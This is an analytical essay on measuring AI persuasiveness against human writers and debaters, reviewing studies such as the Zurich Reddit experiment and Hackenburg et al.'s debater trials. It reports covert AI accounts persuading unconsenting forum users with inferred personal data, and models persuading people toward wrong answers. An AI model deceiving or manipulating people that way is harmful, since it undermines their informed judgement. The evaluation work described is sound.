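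In September 2024, OpenAI noted that this test and the Reddit test ranked o1-preview and GPT-4o in the same order, and took this as a sign that both tests were robust. But in both tests, people judge how persuasive a text seems, so the results could easily agree and still be poor guides to whether a text changes opinions.

OpenAI's *deep research system card*, on a model that searches the web and writes long reports, again gives a score of 80–90% on the Reddit test but leaves out the comparison between models. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion because the real-world risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and expose others to it repeatedly. It thought deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, however good its arguments were.

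### "More persuasive 64.4% of the time"

Researchers can also express changes of opinion as a win rate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans each debate either another participant or GPT-4 in writing for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned sides on 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

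In the best-known result, GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the pairs in which the AI and the human "were not equally persuasive". For example, if one person debates GPT-4, another with the same initial opinion debates a human, and both give the same answer afterwards, the figure excludes that pair.

The 64.4% matches a simple conversion of the study's main estimate, an odds ratio. The *odds* of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Salvi and colleagues estimated that debating personalised GPT-4 multiplied the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side by 1.812, an increase of 81.2%. Dividing 1.812 by 1 + 1.812 gives 64.4%. The 95% interval for the increase in odds, 26.0% to 160.7%, converts in the same way to a range of 56% to 72%.

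An 81% increase in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage increase in probability. If 30% of people sided with their opponent after debating a human (an invented figure), the odds would be 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which means that 44% would side with GPT-4. The ends of the interval give 35% and 53%.

The conversion to 64.4% is exact when there are only two possible answers, but with five it tends to be slightly too high. Suppose that, after debating a human, 20%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10% of people give the five possible answers, from least to most agreement with the opponent. If we apply the odds ratio to these invented figures, GPT-4 does better in 49% of all pairs and the human in 30%, with 21% tied. Excluding ties, GPT-4 wins 62% of pairs, rather than 64.4%.

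In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that personalised GPT-4 led humans by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports the averages behind this lead. People who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. The researchers suspected that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing their own side before reading the opponent's case. The study had no control group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent, so it can measure the difference between AI and human persuasion but not the effect of either.

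The standard deviation of these opinion shifts was about 1.2 points, so the lead was about 0.3 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumption, OpenAI's ratings imply a gap at least four times as large. The two comparisons used different models and human baselines, but the difference in gap size is a reason not to treat a win rate based on ratings as a measure of opinion change.

The 64.4% also applies only to GPT-4 with personal information. Without that information, the odds were 21.9% higher than for human opponents, with an interval from −16.2% to +77.3%, so GPT-4 might have been better or worse than the humans. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. They now say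 the comparison can't establish that personal information helped.

The study was also far too small to find wins on individual topics. Salvi and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 outperformed humans on average "across every topic and demographic", but personalised GPT-4 had only five debates on each topic. Even when the ten topics on which people had the strongest opinions are combined, the interval for the change in odds runs from −14.7% to +216.1%.

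### Better than the average user, or better than most users?

*Can AI Change Your View?*, a 2025 extended abstract by University of Zurich researchers, reports a test of AI on r/ChangeMyView itself. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers counted how many replies earned a delta. Deltas are a more direct measure of persuasion than outside ratings because they come from the person whose view was at stake.

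The posters had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with an AI. For some, a model first inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the researchers planned to tell the forum only after it ended. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users and Reddit objected strongly, and the researchers decided not to publish a full paper.

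The abstract compares the AI with the forum's average and with individual people. The "users" in the table had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Source of replies | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
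| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human replies | 2.7% | | |

The AI trained on successful replies earned deltas more than three times as often as the human average, but about a quarter of the experts did better. The average is easy to beat because nearly all replies fail to earn a delta. A claim like "more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users" requires a ranking of individual people.

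The human average also matters for OpenAI's test. If OpenAI had sampled human replies at random, about 97% of them would have failed to change the poster's mind, so beating them would not be very impressive. But OpenAI described collecting "persuasive" replies, which might mean ones that had earned a delta. A win rate of 80–90% would then be a much stronger result.

The Zurich percentiles are less precise than they look. For the AI with personal information, the 95% interval for the share of replies earning a delta is 13% to 25%. At 13%, which lies between the two lower AI rates in the table, the AI would rank somewhere between the 75th and 96th percentiles among experts. The abstract nevertheless describes the result as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

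The AI and the humans also did not compete on equal terms. The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI reply each post received, but humans chose which posts to answer. The AI skipped posts that required recent knowledge. For each remaining post, the system produced 16 drafts, and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. The researchers also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI's success rate would be too high. The researchers did check that the AI's advantage did not come only from replying quickly.

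A high rank on one forum may not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives different examples of peak human ability for different tasks, such as Henry Kissinger for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for in-person political discussions. Neither would necessarily excel at writing replies to strangers on Reddit. To find out whether an AI can beat the best people at a given task, researchers can recruit those people and test them directly, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did with world championship debaters and professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

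## What have studies of AI and human messages found, on average and issue by issue?

In experiments where people read a single written message, AI and human writers have usually been similarly persuasive on average, though the gap has sometimes been much larger for particular texts or issues. Most of the results below come from models that companies replaced long ago, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest.

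### GPT-3 and the propagandists

In their December 2021 propaganda experiment, Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the main point of a real propaganda article, plus three unrelated articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of six topics, and the researchers kept every article of a suitable length, regardless of quality.

On average the AI articles trailed the originals by 3.9 percentage points, but most of the 18 did about as well as the original on the same topic. The researchers named three that did significantly worse, one about Syrian oil and two claiming that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They mentioned none that did significantly better. This is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's result, though it also involves a shared baseline, because both border-wall articles were compared with the same human original.

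Two of the 18 AI articles never made the claim they were supposed to make. Without those two, agreement among readers of AI articles rose from 43.5% to 45.6%, compared with 47.4% for the originals. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the remaining articles were as persuasive as the originals because the gap was no longer significant, but a nonsignificant gap of 1.8 points does not prove that they were equally persuasive. Better instructions, with the main point stated in plain English and the example articles corrected, also raised agreement to 46.4%.

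If a propagandist had used the improved instructions and published only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement would have been 52.7%, 5.3 points above the originals. That figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to score them. If they spread readers evenly over seven articles per topic (the original and three from each set of instructions), each article had about 390 readers and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three equally good articles would then score about 2.1 points above their average by luck. The best articles actually scored 6.3 points above the average, so most of that gain was probably real.

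### Can people tell which AI messages will work?

A real propagandist would usually have to choose articles without a survey. Bai and colleagues tested this kind of choice in their experiments on a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. For each issue, they asked 300 people to read five AI messages and pick the one most likely to persuade someone.

Across the two issues, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points further than unselected AI messages (interval −0.01 to 1.88) and 0.56 points further than messages by members of the public (interval −0.94 to 2.06). People may therefore have some ability to spot the better messages, but the experiments can't rule out that they have none.

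Without selection, the AI was slightly ahead on the smoking ban and slightly behind on assault weapons (interval −1.74 to +0.70). The two differences average −0.13, with an interval of about −1.2 to +1.0. The gap between the two issues is 0.78 points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so there is no good evidence that the AI argued better for one ban than for the other.

Each source had 50 messages on each issue, so a single weak message could hardly have decided the result. But the analysis accounted only for chance variation in which readers took part, not in the messages. If the messages varied in persuasiveness as much as the AI messages in the 24-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues (a standard deviation of 3.42 points), the interval for the smoking ban would widen from about ±1.9 points to ±2.3.

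### GPT-4 against political consultants

The most useful results on individual issues come from *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It compared messages written by GPT-4 and by professional political consultants, arguing each side of three divisive American issues. The 4,955 participants, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, read one message on each issue.

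The researchers tested GPT-4 in two main ways. In the role-playing version, it wrote in the language of the reader's own party, without naming the party. In the plain version, it just argued for the position. Three issues, two directions and two AI versions make twelve comparisons with the consultants. OpenAI's test probably had the same number of topics, directions and AI versions. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and positive values favour the AI. An asterisk marks a significant lead in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

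| Position argued | Usual political side | Role-playing GPT-4 | Plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | Right | +6.69* | +4.14* |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | +4.88* | +3.39* |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | Right | +5.94* | +6.27* |
| US elections are not rigged | Left | −1.58 | +0.86 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | Left | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | +1.15 | +1.49 |
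| Average | | +2.66 | +2.68 |

GPT-4 was ahead on the raw estimates in nine of the twelve comparisons, and six of those leads were statistically significant. Five of the six remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six tests in each column. The exception is the plain version's lead on deportations.

Chance is a poor explanation for the differences between positions. The published estimates and p-values imply a Cochran's Q of at least 35 for the role-playing version, if the six results are independent. If the true difference were the same for every position, Q would average 5.

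All six significant wins were for positions associated with the political right. GPT-4 may have been better at arguing for those positions, or the consultants may have written weaker messages for them. Both versions of GPT-4 won on the same three positions, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both competed with the consultants' messages.

The left–right pattern is less certain than the individual wins because it rests on only six positions. Even if political side made no difference, the three largest AI leads would all fall on the same side one time in ten. A test on more issues would show whether the pattern holds.

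The overall result also depends on how the positions are grouped. In their preregistered analysis, the researchers averaged the "for" messages and the "against" messages separately. Role-playing GPT-4 led by a significant 4.24 points on the "for" side and a nonsignificant 1.08 points on the "against" side. But "for" and "against" depend on how the researchers worded each statement, and each group mixes left-wing and right-wing positions. When the same six results are grouped by political side, the AI leads by 5.8 points on right-wing positions and trails by 0.5 on left-wing ones.

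### Twenty-four models and ten human messages

None of the 24 models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in spring 2024 was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. According to the journal version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), only 5% of the 25,982 participants were assigned to a human message, or about 130 for each of the ten issues. The two leading models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, each had about 240 readers per issue.

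Those numbers are too small for the study to reliably detect wins on individual issues. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the interval for one leading model on one issue would extend about 5 points on either side of the estimate. The study could easily have missed leads as large as some of GPT-4's over the consultants.

The experiment was better suited to comparing models with each other, and the gaps between models did vary by issue. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was about 2.9 points more persuasive on average, but this advantage had a standard deviation of about 2 points across issues. One model's lead over another can therefore be large on some issues and almost absent on others. The same could be true of an AI's lead over humans, though these figures do not measure it.

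Much of the advantage of larger models seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the leading models already did almost perfectly. The best-fitting curve suggested that a model ten times the assumed size of the 2024 leaders would gain less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore did not expect size alone to improve single messages much further. They had not trained any of the models specifically to persuade, and noted that doing so might raise the limit.

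### What does the average of twelve comparisons describe?

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues came out in December 2025 and covers 17,422 participants. Its search for studies ended on 22 May. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and human messages was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. An estimated 76% of the variation in results across studies (I²) reflected real differences between them rather than chance.

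Hölbling and colleagues did not report τ, but it can be estimated roughly by assuming that all twelve results were equally precise. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.036 for the average, so each result has a total variance of about 12 × 0.036² = 0.0155. The real variance is 76% of that, or 0.0118, and τ is its square root, ≈ 0.11.

The 95% interval for the true difference in a new study of the same kind then runs from about −0.23 to +0.27 standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points (again invented), that would be from a human lead of about 6 points to an AI lead of about 7. The near-zero average is a fair summary of the whole collection, but it predicts individual studies poorly because only about a third of them would have a true difference within 0.05 standard deviations of zero.

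This τ describes how much results vary between experiments, not between issues within an experiment. The twelve comparisons used different models, human baselines, formats and measures. Five were conversations, so the average does not apply to written messages alone. Another five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

These differences are hard to separate with only seven studies. The table of included studies shows that each has its own combination of model family, format and subject area, and the combined analysis has six adjustable numbers. The analysis can therefore closely match the seven studies' averages almost regardless of the real causes, so Hölbling and colleagues were right to worry about overfitting.

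The fitted numbers also imply that GPT-3 would out-persuade humans by 0.66 standard deviations in conversations about health, a combination that none of the studies tested. That prediction is implausible, since the largest lead the numbers imply for any combination in the data is 0.22, for GPT-4 in political debates. Using this analysis to predict where AI will win would be unwise.

The overall average, by contrast, was fairly stable, and stayed nonsignificant whichever study Hölbling and colleagues left out. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, found an average of 0.01 across eight studies and 20,184 participants. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments on older kinds of AI communicators, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, and also found them as persuasive as humans overall.

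Even a stable average can be out of date if the studies behind it are old. Nearly half of the participants in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis came from two experiments in which an older Claude model was about as persuasive as human campaign material. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in a similar setting, the chatbots were more persuasive than the video advertisements on both issues. Because that study compared chatbots with videos, it offers only indirect evidence about written messages.

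### Newer models as writing assistants

Röttger and colleagues' study of AI writing assistance is more recent and uses far more texts. In June 2026, 7,996 people in the UK read paragraphs from a set of 800. Humans wrote half of the set, and AI wrote the other half, which included any edits the human writers had made. The AI paragraphs came from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, all available in mid-2025. Each participant read two human paragraphs, two AI-assisted ones and an irrelevant control text, all on different topics.

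The AI led by 1.41 points on average, but the human baseline was fairly easy to beat because the writers were members of the public who had been asked to explain their opinions. They were offered no prize for changing anyone's mind. The researchers had also removed pairs in which the writer clearly preferred their own version.

Röttger and colleagues did not choose the 800 paragraphs at random either. Earlier readers had rated each human paragraph and its AI-assisted counterpart on qualities such as clarity and confidence, and the study used the 200 pairs whose ratings differed most and the 200 whose ratings differed least. The AI-assisted paragraphs led by 2.87 points in the first group and had no significant lead in the second (p = 0.88). The overall lead of 1.41 points therefore averages two extremes, and the lead for a typical pair could be higher or lower.

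The contrast between the groups is good evidence that the AI's lead really varies from text to text. The researchers used one set of readers to form the groups and another to measure persuasion, so the winner's curse can't explain the larger lead. The lead also grew steadily with the size of the rating differences, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the lead being statistically significant in one group and not in the other.

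Weak human writing probably accounts for part of this variation. In the main study, AI changed readers' impressions most when the human paragraph had made a poor impression. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed confident gained only 2.6. The group with the largest differences therefore probably contained many weak human paragraphs.

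With 400 paragraphs on each side, luck in the choice of texts affects the result much less than in the older studies. The statistical analysis allowed for variation between readers and between political propositions, but not between paragraphs. Even if paragraphs varied as much as the messages in the 24-model study, that variation would contribute only about 0.24 points to the standard error of the overall difference.

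### How often do researchers publish results for each issue?

To check a win on a particular issue, readers need the difference between AI and human on that issue and a measure of its uncertainty. Of the five experimental studies in this section, only the one by Bai and colleagues gives an interval for the difference on every issue where it compared AI with humans, and it did so on only two issues. In their study of political consultants, Hackenburg and colleagues gave an estimate and a p-value for each position and put the data and messages online. Goldstein and colleagues charted agreement with intervals for every article, but readers have to calculate the differences themselves.

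The main results of the 24-model study and the writing-assistance study do not include an AI–human difference for each issue, though both teams made their research materials public. Anthropic also released its data but reported averages across all its claims. OpenAI published neither intervals nor underlying data for its twelve comparisons.

Some papers do not report enough to calculate an overall difference. Hölbling and colleagues found eleven studies with a suitable design, but four lacked the necessary statistics. They emailed the authors, did not get enough information, and left the four studies out.

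## Does AI's lead over expert persuaders hold for every issue and every opponent?

AI and human writers were about equally persuasive on average in the older studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, but newer models have clearly beaten human persuaders in live text conversations.

In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards one of two answers. The partner was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Claude led by 3.5 points (interval 0.8 to 6.1)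 when it argued for right answers and by 10.3 points (interval 5.9 to 14.8) when it argued for wrong ones.

Human persuaders who argued for the right answer succeeded 85% of the time, which left Claude at most 15 points to gain, and it gained 23% of them. For wrong answers, Claude gained 16% of the 65 points available, so its larger gain in points there does not show that it has a special talent for deception.

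Claude's lead also shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first, as people became less willing to accept the wrong answers it argued for. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders (+3.2 points, p = .073), but it did lead when arguing for wrong answers. The first version of Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) covered only Claude, and the title is broader than the later results support.

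### Stronger human opponents

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models against people who were much better at persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions before and after talking with an AI or a human who argued for it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

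The researchers used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the models to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best of the eight tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI's persuasiveness. The 56 debaters included four world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

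| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

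The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, perhaps because they had no practice conversations on the platform and were presumably more used to talking in person.

The AI's 4.6-point lead over debaters may be an underestimate. It is the gap between the debaters' effect and the AI's average effect across three experiments, but only the first experiment randomly assigned people to either AI or debaters. In that experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points (interval 4.6 to 7.4).

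### Ten issues and 49 subgroups

Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the first two experiments and found a significant AI lead on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.25 significant AI leads across the ten.

The lead probably varies between issues. For the smallest lead, 3.0 points, to be significant, its standard error must be below about 1.5 points. If every issue had a standard error of 1.5 points and the same true lead, the ten estimates would span 6.6 points or more only about 6% of the time. A range of 6.6 points suggests that the standard deviation of the true leads across issues (τ) is very roughly 1.5 points.

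The AI's average lead over all the human persuaders in these experiments was about 6 points, and the 95% prediction interval for its lead on a similar new issue would run from about 2 to 10 points. Its average lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points. If that lead varies across issues by the same amount, the interval would run from about 1 to 8 points, so the AI would still be ahead on nearly every issue.

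The results for each issue appear to compare the AI with all human persuaders combined, from random laypeople to trained debaters. On the issue where the AI led by only 3.0 points, its lead over the best debaters could therefore be close to zero.

The AI and the humans also argued only one side of each issue. GPT-4's significant wins over political consultants were all for positions on the political right, so an AI that leads on one side of an issue might not lead on the other. However, the debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, which should have helped the humans.

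The researchers also used 14 characteristics, such as demographics and political views, to divide the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups. The AI had a significant lead in 45 of them. Each person belongs to one subgroup for every characteristic, so the 45 results are not independent.

After a correction for multiple tests, two of the 14 characteristics significantly affected the size of the lead. The AI led by 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and by 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive (at the 75th percentile). Supporters had less room to move, which probably explains part of this gap. The AI also led by more among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

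### Could one of the human persuaders match the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, including two each for the 43 debaters who returned for the second experiment. Without partial pooling, three of the estimates were significantly higher than the AI's in one-sided tests at the 5% level.

Three persuaders appeared to do better than the AI. If all of them were only as persuasive as the AI, luck would produce about 16 such wins, and a count as low as three would then occur in fewer than one in 10,000 studies, assuming the estimates were independent. If the persuaders were several points worse than the AI, each would need much luckier conversations to appear better, so there would be fewer false wins. We would therefore expect few wins if the AI's average lead is real and most persuaders are less persuasive than it is.

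It is much weaker evidence that nobody can match the AI. The published intervals imply that, after accounting for people's starting opinions, their final ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 22 points. An average debater had about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the standard error for one debater is about 22/√18 ≈ 5 points. Even a debater who was truly 5 points more persuasive than the AI would beat it by a statistically significant margin only about a quarter of the time.

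After partial pooling, the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. But coached debaters averaged 9.7, so the pooling moved even the best debater's estimate almost all the way to the group average.

The model pulls individual estimates strongly toward the average because it estimated little true variation between persuaders. For elite debaters, it estimated the standard deviation of true persuasiveness as exactly zero. The 56 debaters may still have differed, because an estimate of zero occurs when results vary no more than noise alone would produce, and the noise here is large. If the true standard deviation were 2 points, the estimate would still be zero roughly a quarter of the time.

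To be cautious, the researchers replaced the zero with 0.7 points, the standard deviation for all groups combined. They then calculated that a new persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being better than the AI. But with a standard deviation of 0.7 and a standard error of 5, the pooling formula keeps only about 2% of a debater's distance from the average (0.49/25.49), so a debater whose raw result was 10 points above average would end up 0.2 points above it.

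The 0.1% figure also depends on how much debaters vary. If coached debaters varied with a standard deviation of 2 points around an average 4.1 points below the AI, about 2% of them would be better than it. A group of 43 would then be slightly more likely than not to include at least one. If a few people are exceptional in a way that a bell curve does not capture, pooling would tend to hide them.

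To find out whether a particular champion can beat the AI, researchers would need many more conversations with that person. About 200 would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

### What if the AI has to write like a human?

For the second experiment, the 43 returning debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to +2.5), and the AI still led by 4.1 points (interval 2.5 to 5.7).

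The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. The interval for the remaining difference was −1.7 to +1.6 points, which rules out a 2-point lead for either side and is good evidence that the two were closely matched on average.

The unrestricted AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and started replying in less than a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, and at that pace a reply as long as the AI's would take them more than eight minutes. Participants weren't told who they were talking to, but the AI's speed may have revealed that it was an AI.

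The extra words probably help because they contain more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and they limited length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which difference produced the lead.

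Whether AI is "more persuasive" than debaters therefore depends on what the comparison holds equal. A campaign deciding whether to replace human texters should compare them with an unrestricted AI, because that is what the campaign would use. Testing whether AI makes better use of the same number of words requires comparing it with humans at equal length and speed, and AI had no lead under those conditions.

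The chat platform also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap with AI.

### How far do the results apply?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" in his newsletter *Import AI 462* (2026), but noted that humans could match an artificially restricted AI. No independent team appears to have repeated the study yet. The published replies mostly accept the results but question how much they matter outside an experiment.

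In the fourth experiment, people gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking to professional canvassers. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations.

The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

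The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who points out that most people may rarely give 14 minutes of sincere attention to an opposing view. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

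Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found little sign of any. In one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the average targeted voter would have moved by about 0.2 points. But human texters also have to get a reply first, so the low response rate does not show that humans would have done better.

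The results also apply to conversations, whereas OpenAI compared GPT-4o with professional writers of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

Speed matters much less in an article. A professional can spend days gathering facts, and an editor can give both sides the same word limit. If the AI leads in chat mainly because it can supply more information in the time available, its lead over professional article writers should be smaller and may not exist.

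## How should the threshold for "more persuasive" be set?

OpenAI fixed its thresholds for GPT-4o before it saw the results, but it never published them. Anyone who sets a threshold for another model has to decide which humans to compare the AI with, what outcome to measure, which summary of the results to use, and how large a lead would matter. They should decide before seeing the data, because afterwards some combination of choices will usually support the conclusion they prefer.

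The choice of humans to compare with AI depends on the purpose of the test. If the worry is that propagandists will replace paid writers with a model, the test should compare the AI with the kind of writer they hire now. If the worry is that AI could sway a referendum in a way no campaign can today, the test should compare it with the best persuaders a campaign could find.

A change of opinion is better evidence of persuasion than a rating of persuasiveness, which OpenAI used for its 95th-percentile threshold. Behaviour is better still where researchers can measure it, since people may report a new opinion on a survey without acting on it.

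A company could accurately summarize the same data in several ways that lead to different verdicts. In the twelve invented differences from earlier, the AI's average lead is zero, with an interval of ±1.9 points. The same differences imply that the AI truly leads by more than 2 points on about 21% of new issues. Someone free to argue only the AI's best issue could expect a lead of about 2.7 points, the pooled estimate for instance 1.

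The right summary depends on how much choice the AI's user has. A campaign has to argue about whatever issues dominate the election, so it needs to know the share of issues on which the AI is actually more persuasive than humans. A propagandist can try fifty drafts and publish one, so the relevant figure is how persuasive the best draft is.

### How large a lead matters?

The *margin*, δ, is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Researchers have to choose it based on the consequences of persuasion, because statistical formulas can't determine it.

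Suppose a regulator cares about how people vote several months after reading a text. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, about a quarter of the AI's original lead over human persuaders remained. At that rate, a 2-point lead straight after reading would shrink to about half a point by the vote. If half a point could decide a close referendum, 2 points is a sensible margin for an experiment that measures opinions immediately. (The estimate comes from conversations, and the effects of a short article may fade faster.)

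The margin is also easier to judge when compared with the human effect. Two points is about a quarter of the effect that elite debaters had in conversation, but about 60% of the effect of the human messages on the smoking ban. With that margin, AI messages on the smoking ban could have less than half the effect of the human ones and still count as "not meaningfully worse".

A threshold that requires only a tie also needs a margin. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, AI text earned a Medium rating if it was comparable to typical human writing. A margin would have defined how much less persuasive the AI text could be and still count as comparable.

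### What can a confidence interval show?

Once researchers have chosen δ, they can read several different claims off one 95% confidence interval for the difference.

| Claim about the AI | What the interval must look like |
|---|---|
| More persuasive (*superiority*) | Lower bound above 0 |
| More persuasive by a margin that matters (*superiority by a margin*) | Lower bound above δ |
| Not worse by more than the margin (*non-inferiority*) | Lower bound above −δ |
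| Not better by more than the margin | Upper bound below δ |
| Neither better nor worse by more than the margin (*equivalence*) | Both bounds between −δ and δ |

The next table applies a 2-point margin, chosen for illustration, to the invented results and to five real ones from earlier sections. "Unclear" means the interval is consistent with more than one answer.

| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | AI more persuasive? | By more than 2 points? | Equivalent? |
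|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve invented results | 0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | Unclear | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 and the public on a smoking ban | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-3 and the public on assault weapons | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI and debaters at similar length and speed | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) | Unclear | No | Yes |
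| AI and human persuaders, months later | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The AI is non-inferior in all six rows. Neither GPT-3 result is significant, but only the one on assault weapons establishes equivalence. In the last row, the lead is statistically significant but not clearly large enough to matter, although the margin for opinions measured months later should probably be smaller than 2 points.

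With a margin of 1.5 points, the invented average would no longer count as equivalent. Statisticians often test equivalence with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval fits within the margin. Here that interval is ±1.54 points, so the average narrowly fails this test too.

The conclusion from the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues also depends on the margin. Their interval for the average difference runs from −0.048 to 0.093 standard deviations. At a margin of 0.1, AI and humans are equivalent on average. At a margin of 0.05, AI is non-inferior, but it could be better than humans by more than 0.05.

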